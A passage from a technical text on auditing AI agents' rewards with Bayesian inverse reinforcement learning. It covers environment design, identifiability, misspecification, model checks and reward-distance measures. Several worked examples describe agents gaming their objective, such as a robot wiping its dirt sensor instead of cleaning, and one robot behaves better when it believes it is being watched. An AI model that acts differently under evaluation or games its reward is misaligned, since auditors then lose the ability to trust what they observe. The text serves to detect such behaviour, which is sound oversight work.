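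Amin and Singh's procedure assumes an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely. To find the state with the highest reward, the experimenter arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying in s forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. It prefers the gamble when

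p R(worst) + (1 − p) R(best) > R(s).

The experimenter estimates R(s) by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of p, again for all states at once. With 100 states, the experimenter needs about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to estimate every reward to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

Few auditors have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a grid of 10 by 10 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell's reward was above 5, even for the best of many mazes and settings. It fell to 0.97 with 25 random mazes and to 0.27 with 25 mazes chosen one at a time. The selection rule picks the maze that will rule out the largest volume of the remaining possible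 reward functions if the agent responds in the least informative way. With random selection, the error stopped falling, possibly because typical random mazes provided no further information.

### When two environments are enough

A noisy agent reveals more in each environment, so the auditor may need only two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a maximum-causal-entropy agent with a known β, whose reward may depend on the state and the action. Its behaviour in one environment determines this reward up to potential shaping. Suppose the auditor observes it under transition probabilities T₁ and discount factor γ₁, and again under T₂ and γ₂. Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation

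Φ₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s, a, s′) Φ₁(s′) = Φ₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s, a, s′) Φ₂(s′), for every s and a,

holds only when Φ₁ or Φ₂ is constant. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. Each side of the equation is a shaping term with its sign reversed. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, ambiguity remains if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same reward.

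*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a rank test for this condition. For each action a, the auditor writes the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action, and then stacks the results for all actions. With N states, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2N − 1. The same test works for a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, because its behaviour also leaves only shaping undetermined.

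The delivery robot moves between three places, so the rank must be 5 to determine its reward up to a constant. Its behaviour in the original building fitted both a reward for deliveries and a reward for returning to the depot. If the auditor also observes it in a building where nobody can leave the workshop, those two rewards can be told apart, but the rank is only 4. The auditor could still add 1 to the reward for leaving the server room, add 0.5 to the reward for staying there and subtract 0.5 from the reward for entering, without changing the robot's choices in either building. If the server room also locks behind the robot, the rank rises to 5.

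Changing only the discount factor can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition in this case is that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank N − 1. The delivery robot's original building meets this condition. At γ = 0.5, the robot leaves the workshop 73% of the time under either reward. At γ = 0.9, it would leave 81% of the time under the reward for deliveries and 69% under the other. An auditor can rarely change a trained agent's discount factor, but a fixed chance at each step that the run will end has the same effect if the agent takes it into account.

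In practice, the environments need to differ substantially. If they are almost the same, small errors in the estimated policies will cause large errors in the reward, even if the rank is high enough. When the auditor has estimated each transition matrix to within ε, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed ε√(2m) times the larger discount factor, where m is the number of actions. Their results also assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it does, new transitions add new unknown rewards.

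### What more environments cannot reveal

Some rewards don't affect behaviour in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an agent in any number of environments cannot identify its full reward if the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent and of everything else. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

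An auditor can ignore such a bonus when predicting what the agent will do after deployment. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a windy grid with 400 states. After they had observed agents under four wind patterns, further patterns revealed nothing new about the reward. They could not recover the true reward, but the one they inferred still led to the optimal policy under a wind pattern they had not used. They also give an exact test for whether two environments determine behaviour in a third. Adding the third environment to the matrix must raise its rank by exactly N. An auditor with a model of the deployment environment can run this test before observing the agent.

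A short feature list makes the reward easier to identify. In a 400-state model of a firm deciding how much to invest, two environments gave a matrix with a rank of 552, far below the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the matrix for the restricted problem had full rank, 803, so the weights were unique. This result depends on the feature list being right, as the delivery robot's rival lists showed.

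### Three ways to score a situation

These conditions tell an auditor whether a set of environments is sufficient, but not which one to try next. A posterior can guide that choice. One criterion is expected information gain, the average reduction in the posterior's entropy after seeing the agent's choice. For a situation x, it equals

H[average of P(a | x, w)] − average of H[P(a | x, w)],

where H is entropy and both averages are over the posterior for w. It is high when each plausible set of weights makes a confident prediction but the predictions disagree. Merely noisy choices score low.

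A simpler criterion is the posterior variance of the difference in value between two options. If the options' features differ by the vector d and the posterior covariance is Σ, this variance is dᵀΣd. The third criterion, from Brown and colleagues, is worst-case loss. They find the best policy for the MAP reward. Then, for each reward sampled from the posterior, they calculate how much less value this policy earns under that reward, starting from a given state, than the best policy for that reward. They query the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest.

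For the cleaning robot after its first 20 choices, all three criteria favour a choice between cleaning the floor and wiping the sensor.

| Criterion | Clean or do nothing | Clean the floor or wipe the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward difference | 0.47 | 8 |
| Expected information gain | 0.035 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 95th percentile of loss | 0 | 4.7 |

The two variances are those of the sum and the difference of the weights under the Laplace approximation.

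Variance can mislead because, unlike information gain, it ignores how predictable the robot's choice is. After all 30 choices, the sensor weight is 2.01 ± 0.57. A choice between wiping ten sensors and doing nothing has a variance of 32, compared with 0.82 for another choice between floor and sensor. But the robot will almost certainly wipe the ten sensors, so the auditor would learn almost nothing.

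Worst-case loss depends on which policy the auditor evaluates. Brown and colleagues evaluate the learner's best-guess policy because they want a robot that performs well, but their calculation works for any policy. An auditor could instead evaluate the intended policy and look for situations where the agent might gain most, under its own reward function, by departing from that policy.

None of these criteria can correct a bad posterior. For example, the factorised Gaussian for the cleaning robot gives the same variance, 0.89, to both kinds of choice, so an auditor who relied on it would have no reason to prefer the kind that separates the features.

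### How much careful selection saves

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite list of candidate rewards, each of which implies a best action in every state. Their method queries the state where the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, disagree most about that action. Under certain conditions, including that the auditor doesn't underestimate the agent's error rate, the probability of ending with the wrong candidate after t queries is at most

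|H| (1 − λ)ᵗ,

where |H| is the number of candidates and λ depends on the noise and on how informative the available states are. Doubling the number of candidates therefore adds only a fixed number of queries. With 500 candidates and an expert who erred 10% of the time, the method needed about 10 queries in a driving task with 16,875 states, but about 20 in a maze with only 900. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because nearly all of its rewards were zero, so many candidates implied the same actions over large areas. They also point out that if every possible policy is a candidate, the answer in one state reveals nothing about any other, and careful selection hardly helps.

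In a grid-world test by Brown and colleagues, choosing queries at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as choosing them by a worst-case criterion to bring the worst loss below 0.01. In another test, a method based on information gain learned more per query but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the worst-case criterion. The auditor can also use the worst-case criterion to decide when to stop, for example when the 95th percentile of the loss falls below 5% of the best achievable value.

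Both criteria depend on a posterior that responds properly to new data. Bajgar and colleagues tested this by using each method to choose the starting states of up to 30 short demonstrations in small grids. With information gain, QVIRL nearly matched the sampler ValueWalk. AVRIL, whose reported uncertainty doesn't reflect the amount of evidence, stopped improving after 10 queries. In a simulated spacecraft landing, QVIRL did substantially better with either information gain or worst-case loss than with random queries.

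### Changing an agent's companions

An agent that helps another may value the other's success, or it may simply profit from it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate these explanations by changing the agent's companions. In a group of n agents, they write agent i's reward as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other agents' r),

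where rᵢ is its private reward and λᵢ its altruism. An agent with λ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, one with λ = 0 ignores the others, and one with a negative λ wants them to do badly.

New companions act differently, so they change the transition probabilities an agent faces. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use a version of Rolland and colleagues' rank condition. They prove that if each of n + 1 agents appears in two groups whose behaviour differs enough to meet the condition, the auditor can determine every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant. The theorem assumes that each group has reached an equilibrium of noisy best responses.

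They tested this in random three-player games with 512 states, using four agents and 200 trajectories in total. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, their main method had an error of 0.352 in altruism when all the trajectories came from one group, and 0.024 when they came from all four possible groups. The error in private rewards fell by a factor of seven. A second method, which assumed equilibrium play outright, improved only from 0.059 to 0.040. That assumption was correct in this test, which may explain why the method did well with one group.

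In a simulated kitchen, the researchers inferred the private rewards of mildly antisocial cooks, then used those rewards to build partners with chosen levels of altruism. Raising the altruism level made these partners more helpful, but with a competing method that had not separated altruism from private reward, raising it didn't help the other cook and sometimes made things worse.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's private rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. An AI agent that cooperates with copies of itself but not with other systems would violate the second assumption. They use whatever groups are available and leave actively selecting groups to future work.

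### What designed tests can miss

A selection criterion can only target differences between rewards that the auditor has listed. Melo and Lopes always included the true reward among their 500 candidates, but an auditor of a trained system has no such guarantee. Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor is next to its charger, and the robot actually favours staying near the charger. If the feature list contains only floor and sensor, the posterior will settle on the sensor, the auditor will stop testing, and no criterion will select a situation in which the charger has been moved. The auditor can spend some of the runs on situations chosen at random, or designed by somebody who hasn't seen the feature list, and check the model's predictions there. These runs reveal less about the listed weights but are more likely to reveal behaviour that the model fails to predict.

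All the identification results also assume that the agent keeps the same reward and adapts its behaviour to each environment, which is less likely to hold in artificial situations. The agent may recognise a test and behave differently, or its training may not have prepared it for the situation. Suppose the delivery robot's network has only learned habits, so it keeps choosing the same actions with the same probabilities even when the workshop and server room lock behind it. It tries the locked doors 73% of the time. The rank condition holds, so the auditor finds a reward that is unique up to a constant: 1 for delivering, −2 for entering the server room and 1 for trying to return to the depot. This reward fits the behaviour in both buildings perfectly, but it only restates the robot's habits. It gives every place the same value, so the robot never has a reason to consider where an action leads.

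Observing the agent in more environments would not expose this error, because the same reward would keep predicting the habits correctly. Before inferring a reward, the auditor should check that the agent responds to consequences, for example by testing whether it tries a door less often once the door no longer opens. Letting the agent practise in the new building would give it a chance to adapt, but if practising involves further training, it may change the reward the auditor is trying to measure.

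## When the assumed model of the agent is wrong

A posterior over rewards depends on an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given its reward. If that assumption is wrong, which statisticians call misspecification, the posterior can concentrate on a reward that the agent does not have, and more data of the same kind will narrow the posterior without correcting the error. Some differences between rewards never show in behaviour, even when the assumption is right.

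### Behaviour as the product of a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how the agent chooses. They had humans in mind, but their mathematics covers any agent. The argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour comes from a planner and a reward. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). It contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.
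2. Many pairs produce the same policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.
3. A preference for simple explanations does not eliminate the absurd pairs, because some of them are almost as simple as any pair can be.
4. The pair that people would call reasonable is more complex than those absurd pairs.

If all four hold, even an observer who knows the whole policy and prefers simple explanations will not infer the intended reward. The observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption", a further assumption about the planner or the reward that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

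Suppose a delivery robot always carries parcels from the depot to the workshop and comes straight back for more. At least four pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fully rational: finds the policy with the highest value | 3 for each delivery |
| Fully anti-rational: finds the policy with the lowest value | −3 for each delivery |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot's policy does, 0 for anything else |
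| Indifferent: returns this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

The rational robot, which maximises R, and the anti-rational robot, which minimises −R, behave identically in every building because the two calculations are the same. Observing the robot in more environments therefore cannot show which of the two it is, although doing so removes much ambiguity when the planner is known.

For the third step, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce the greedy pair or the indifferent pair. These two pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Turning a pair into its opposite takes two minus signs. Counting running time as well as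 length makes little difference.

The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. A reasonable account of a shopper, for example, would have to include the reason irrelevant numbers affect the price the shopper will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any one account contains a lot of information that is not in the behaviour.

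### What an auditor of an AI system can add

The anti-rational pair is a serious problem for anyone trying to help the observed agent, because acting on −R would give the agent the opposite of what it wants. It matters much less in an audit. Under both descriptions, the delivery robot will bring about deliveries wherever it can, and the auditor can define "reward" as whatever the agent acts to increase. Bayesian IRL does this by requiring β to be positive. When an agent chooses between finished outputs, only the product of β and the reward affects its choices, so reversing both signs would leave those choices the same.

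Simplicity also matters more than the third step implies. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program. If the shortest description of an agent is a planner with a reward, and turning it into the indifferent pair takes another 20 bits, the original is about a million times more probable under the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann treat pairs whose lengths differ by less than a fixed constant as comparable, but a Bayesian auditor would not ignore such odds. This reply holds only if the agent has such a compact description, and nobody knows whether large neural networks do.

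It can still be hard to tell whether an agent that fails to do something is unwilling or unable, and whether an agent that behaves well is pursuing a reward or only following habits. An auditor of an AI system has evidence on these questions that an observer of people lacks. The developers know which reward they trained the agent on and how well it scored, which is direct evidence of its skill in those environments. The auditor can also train a copy to do what the original does not do. If the copy succeeds after very little training, the original probably had the ability. Knowing how the agent was trained is weaker evidence against habits, because training selects for behaviour that scores well, and habits can score well.

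Changing an agent's beliefs can also distinguish between explanations of its behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls with a strong poker hand, although Bob's confidence suggests that his is even stronger. Either she wants the money and is judging her chances by the cards, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and is judging by his behaviour. If somebody showed her that Bob had the winning hand, she would fold in the first case and call in the second. Inspecting her decision procedure would also show which explanation is right, because it would reveal how she estimates her chances. Auditors can inspect a neural network this way, unlike Alice, but they still have to establish what its internal quantities represent.

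Another option is to train agents on known rewards, using the same method that was used to train the observed agent, and learn the planner from their behaviour. This assumes that the observed agent plans the same way they do. Skalse and Abate mention an earlier attempt to learn a behavioural model separately from the reward, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

All of this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. An auditor avoids the problem they describe by using evidence from outside the behavioural record, and the inferred reward is only as reliable as that evidence.

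### Which errors the standard models tolerate

An assumed model will never be exactly right, so it matters how far a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) answer this for unlimited data in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose that the agent follows one model, while the auditor assumes another and finds a reward that reproduces the observed policy under the assumed model. They count the error as tolerable if every reward the auditor could find this way ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

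| Auditor's assumption | How the agent differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice, or maximum causal entropy | A different β | Correct ranking of policies |
| Boltzmann choice | Takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes, but with another pattern of mistakes | Correct optimal policies, ranking not guaranteed |
| Perfect optimality | Any difference | No guarantee by either standard |
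| Any of these models | A different discount factor or different transition probabilities | No guarantee by either standard |

A wrong β is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. The true β may even vary with the reward, so that an agent chooses more carefully when pursuing one aim than another. Users of the Boltzmann model can take some comfort from the second row, since few real agents make mistakes in exactly the proportions its formula predicts.

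Skalse and Abate study whether small errors in the assumed model have only small effects on the inferred reward. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they are opposites. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Two rewards at distance 0.5 are almost unrelated. The result for the discount factor requires only that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

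Suppose a robot has a reward of 3 for reaching a charger and 4 for reaching a shelf of parcels, with β = 1. Its discount factor is 0.95, but the auditor assumes 0.99. The auditor observes the robot in two situations. In the first, the robot can go to the charger, one step away, or stop and receive nothing. The charger's discounted reward is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so the robot goes there 95% of the time. In the second, it can go to the same charger or take a one-way corridor to the shelf, ten steps away. The shelf's discounted reward is 0.95¹⁰ × 4 = 2.39, so the robot chooses the charger 61% of the time.

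With unlimited data, the auditor learns the values 2.85 and 2.39 exactly. Dividing them by 0.99 and 0.99¹⁰ gives rewards of 2.88 for the charger and 2.65 for the shelf. The auditor concludes that the robot prefers charging to delivering, when the opposite is true. The wrong model reproduces both sets of choices perfectly, so the auditor can't detect the error from the fit. But if the charger and the shelf were both one step away, the auditor would predict that the robot chooses the shelf 44% of the time, when it would choose it 72% of the time.

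A smaller error would have done less harm here. An assumed discount factor of 0.96 would give estimates of 2.97 and 3.60, which are in the right order. The theorems reach more pessimistic conclusions because they allow every possible reward, however extreme. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards can help, for instance by excluding those that depend on the next state. But the agent's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction, and the model may still lack robustness for other reasons.

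They also prove that none of the usual noisy models guarantees that a small error in the estimated policy leads to only a small error in the reward. Nearly indifferent agents are the difficult cases. An agent that chooses one option 50.1% of the time and another that chooses it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. When the error comes from limited data, a posterior handles this correctly because it stays wide enough to include both preferences. It does not correct for a small, steady bias in the agent's choices, which more data would turn into a confident conclusion.

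### Agents that do not discount exponentially

The standard models all multiply future rewards by γ for each step of delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers agents that weigh delays in other ways. Hyperbolic discounting, which fits human choices better, gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + kt). Bounded planning gives full weight to rewards within a fixed number of steps and none to later ones, as some AI planners do.

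Any rule other than exponential discounting can make an agent's preferences change over time. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home (0). Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. An auditor who assumed exponential discounting and saw an agent repeatedly buy memberships without using them would infer that it likes buying memberships.

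Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of an agent that discounts non-exponentially generally does not contain enough information to identify the optimal policy for its reward, even when the discounting rule is known. This problem does not arise for a Boltzmann-rational agent with exponential discounting.

An auditor could instead state only a limit on how much value the agent loses, without specifying how it makes mistakes, as Kim and colleagues do. They construct cases in which such limits almost determine the feasible rewards, while the error of a maximum-entropy estimate does not shrink. This happens because fitting by likelihood tends to assign a high reward to whatever the agent does often, even by mistake. But the method still relies on an assumption about the agent, because a limit that is too strict will exclude the true reward.

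### False beliefs, learning, habits and tests

An agent plans with the transition probabilities it believes in, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose a robot has a reward of 4 for taking a parcel to the workshop and 2 for leaving it in the server room. The workshop door always opens, but the robot believes it opens only a quarter of the time. It therefore values the workshop at 1, and with β = 1 it chooses the server room 73% of the time. An auditor who assumes the robot knows that the door always opens will infer that it prefers the server room. Estimating the belief along with the reward wouldn't help, since a reward of 4 with a believed chance of 25% would lead to the same choices as a reward of 1 with a believed chance of 100%. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to change the belief. Once the robot learns that the door always opens, it will choose the workshop 88% of the time.

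An agent that is still learning violates the assumption that its policy stays the same. Suppose a cleaning robot cleans in 50 of its first 100 choices, while it is exploring, and in 90 of the next 100. Pooling all 200 choices gives a cleaning rate of 70% and an inferred reward for cleaning of about 0.85, while the later 100 alone give 2.20. An auditor can freeze an AI system's network parameters before collecting data, but a language model can still learn within a conversation, so its early and late choices in a long task may need separate analysis.

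An agent may also have habits with no stable reward behind them, like the delivery robot that kept trying locked doors. Habits can look like values when every situation the auditor uses has the same layout. If a language model tends to choose the first of two answers and the auditor always lists the honest one first, the posterior will show a preference for honesty. Swapping the order would reveal the habit. A more general test is to fit the weights separately for each kind of situation. If the estimates differ by much more than their uncertainties allow, no single reward built from the listed features explains the behaviour.

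Finally, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Some language models show signs of recognising evaluations, and the effect on an inferred reward can be large. Suppose the cleaning robot gains 2 from wiping its dirt sensor instead of cleaning, but expects a penalty of 4 if somebody is watching. In a test, it assigns an 80% chance to being watched, so wiping is worth 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, and it wipes the sensor 23% of the time when the alternative is to do nothing. In ordinary use, it assigns a 10% chance, so wiping is worth 1.6 and it wipes the sensor 83% of the time. An auditor with only the test data would infer that wiping has a negative reward, and more tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident. Listing the penalty as a feature would not be enough, because it accompanies the gain in every test and the data cannot separate the two. The auditor needs records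 from ordinary use, or tests that vary the agent's estimate of the chance that it is being watched.

### How well the model fits trained agents

Experiments can partly settle whether trained agents behave roughly as the model assumes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in randomly generated mazes. They trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on one goal followed by another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that the agents had not encountered in training.

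Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the agent choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This average covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze, and leaves out pairs where the agent's choices were close to even. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

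The study also provides evidence on the weighted-sum assumption. Brown and Young measured how far the fitted probabilities were from the agents' choices, including runs in which the agent reached neither object. Random guessing had an average error of 0.368 on their scale. Giving each object a separate score reduced the error to 0.092, and using weighted sums of colour and shape as scores reduced it to 0.125. The weighted sums therefore achieved 88% of the improvement that separate scores did.

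Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Earlier training could also block new preferences. After training on a red cross, an agent that had first learned to seek another red object valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Brown and Young built a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history, using 57 numbers shared by all the agents. It predicted the direction of 88% of clear preferences, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last training stage. An auditor who centres the prior on the most recent training reward therefore leaves out useful evidence.

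These results support the model of noisy choice between objects, but not all of Bayesian IRL. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training and a single random seed for each agent. They did not infer rewards from step-by-step actions, test whether the agents held false beliefs, or study language models. They also did not compare the scores with a model that has no reward. A network that moves towards whichever object looks most like its training goal would also produce consistent scores.

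### Checking the model before trusting the posterior

The most direct check is to predict behaviour that was not used to fit the model. Holding out random choices from the same situations is a weak test, since the auditor with the wrong discount factor would have passed it easily. The held-out situations should differ from the fitted ones in something the model is meant to account for, such as distances, door locks or what the agent has been told. In the example with the charger and the shelf, 100 runs with both objects one step away would be enough to reveal the error, because the model predicts about 44 choices of the shelf, give or take 5, and the auditor would see about 72.

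A posterior predictive check looks for patterns in the original data that the fitted model can't reproduce. The auditor draws a set of weights from the posterior, simulates a record of the same length and calculates a summary of it, repeats this many times, and then compares the simulated summaries with the real one. For the cleaning robot that was still learning, a useful summary is the difference in cleaning rate between the first and second hundred choices. A fixed policy that cleans 70% of the time would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The real difference is 40 points, so the fixed policy is clearly wrong. The overall cleaning rate would not have revealed this, because the model was fitted to match it, so an auditor has to choose summaries with particular failures in mind.

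The third check is to compare the reward model with one without a reward. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes describing a system either as a "device", a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent" that optimises something. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description given the system's behaviour.

In the locked workshop example, one model treats the delivery robot as a device with fixed habits and predicts that it will keep trying the door 73% of the time. Another assumes the robot is rewarded only for deliveries and predicts 50%. If the robot tries the door 73 times in 100, the evidence favours the habit model by about 59,000 to 1.

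The comparison works only if the reward hypothesis is limited to outcomes, such as deliveries. A reward that can depend on every action could include a bonus for trying the door, which would reproduce the habit exactly, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. The result also depends on which devices the auditor includes, because a habit model that is too crude will score lower than the reward model even if the agent has no goal. The auditor should therefore give the habit model access to everything the agent can observe.

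## Turning a posterior over rewards into an audit finding

Developers deciding whether to deploy an agent need answers to specific questions, such as how often a robot will neglect a dirty floor. A posterior over reward weights doesn't answer these questions directly, but once the model of the agent has passed its checks, an auditor can compute the answers by averaging over the posterior.

### Three questions for a posterior

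The simplest check is whether a forbidden feature has a positive weight. The probability that it does is the share of sampled weight vectors in which that weight is positive. The cleaning robot's developers wanted clean floors and placed no value on the dirt sensor's reading. After all 30 choices, the sensor weight is 2.01 ± 0.57, so the probability that it is positive is above 99.9%.

This probability was already about three in four after the first 20 choices, which could not separate the sensor from the floor. The floor weight was just as likely to be positive. An auditor should therefore report the widths of a weight's prior and posterior side by side.

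In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), Ellis, Wigness and colleagues build this caution into a robot that learns which terrain to drive on. They measure the entropy of each weight's posterior, and if it is too high, the robot uses the lowest possible weight. In simulation, the robot completely avoided a dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios. An auditor can similarly treat a forbidden feature as a possible danger until the agent has faced choices that isolate it.

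A positive weight may still be too small to matter. The second question is how likely the agent is to choose a harmful option in a stated situation x:

P(harmful option | x, O) = average over the posterior of P(harmful option | x, w).

Suppose the robot can either wipe its sensor or clean three floors, a choice nobody has observed it make. The MAP weights give an 86% chance that it wipes the sensor, while averaging over the posterior gives 76%. An auditor should report the average with its central 90% credible interval, which is wide, from 21% to 99%.

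The third question is how much the agent's behaviour would cost by the developers' standard. If R° is the intended reward and π_w is the Boltzmann policy for weights w, then

expected loss = average over the posterior of [V*(R°) − V^π_w(R°)].

If the intended reward is 1 per clean floor, wiping the sensor in the new situation loses 3 floors, so the expected loss is about 2.3 floors. The posterior is useful for situations like this one, which are outside the record. The auditor doesn't need it for the ten recorded choices between one floor and the sensor, because the robot wiped the sensor nine times and so lost an average of 0.9 floors per choice.

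### Measuring the distance to the intended reward

An auditor may also want a single number for how far the inferred reward is from the intended one. A useful distance ignores differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. The ordinary distance between the two weight vectors does not ignore them, because multiplying a reward by ten changes its weights but not its ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. An auditor cannot detect these differences from behaviour in one environment.

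Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions, such as uniform ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

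EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it cannot remove S′-redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that can. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". One member of the family takes any fixed policy π, such as random choice, and computes

c(R)(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s),

where V^π is the value of π under R. It then scales each result to length one and takes half the distance between them, which again runs from 0 to 1.

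The delivery robot's intended reward gives 3 for each delivery and 0 for entering the server room or returning to the depot, so its weights are (3, 0, 0). To show how the measures differ, the table compares this reward with four possible inferred rewards, using uniform distributions for EPIC and a random policy for STARC.

| Inferred weights | Ordinary distance | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0, 0) | 27 | 0 | 0 |
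| (0, −3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 4.2 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| (−0.1, 0, 0) | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary distance puts the four rewards in the wrong order. It is largest for a reward that differs only in scale and smallest for one that reverses the ranking of all policies.

EPIC and STARC give different results for the second reward, which is a shaped version of the first for every move the building allows. EPIC also counts impossible moves, such as going straight from the workshop to the server room, which has a reward of −3 under the second reward function and 0 under the first. This difference would matter if somebody built a door between the two rooms. STARC therefore suits an auditor who knows where the agent will be deployed, and EPIC suits one who doesn't. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions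 outside the data it was trained on, where the learned values are unreliable.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, but it is loose. For the delivery robot, it exceeds the largest possible loss unless D is below 0.01.

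Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. They show that EPIC has no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states, the correlation with actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC distance.

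In large environments, auditors have to estimate these distances by sampling, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. Their estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates put the two rewards in the right order, so an auditor could use such estimates to rank candidates but not to declare that a reward is wrong. An auditor can gauge the error by estimating the distance between the intended reward and a shaped copy of it, which would be 0 without sampling error.

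### A high-confidence bound on loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to bound how badly a given policy might do under an unknown reward:

1. Sample N reward functions from the posterior, with the absolute values of the weights summing to one so that losses are comparable.
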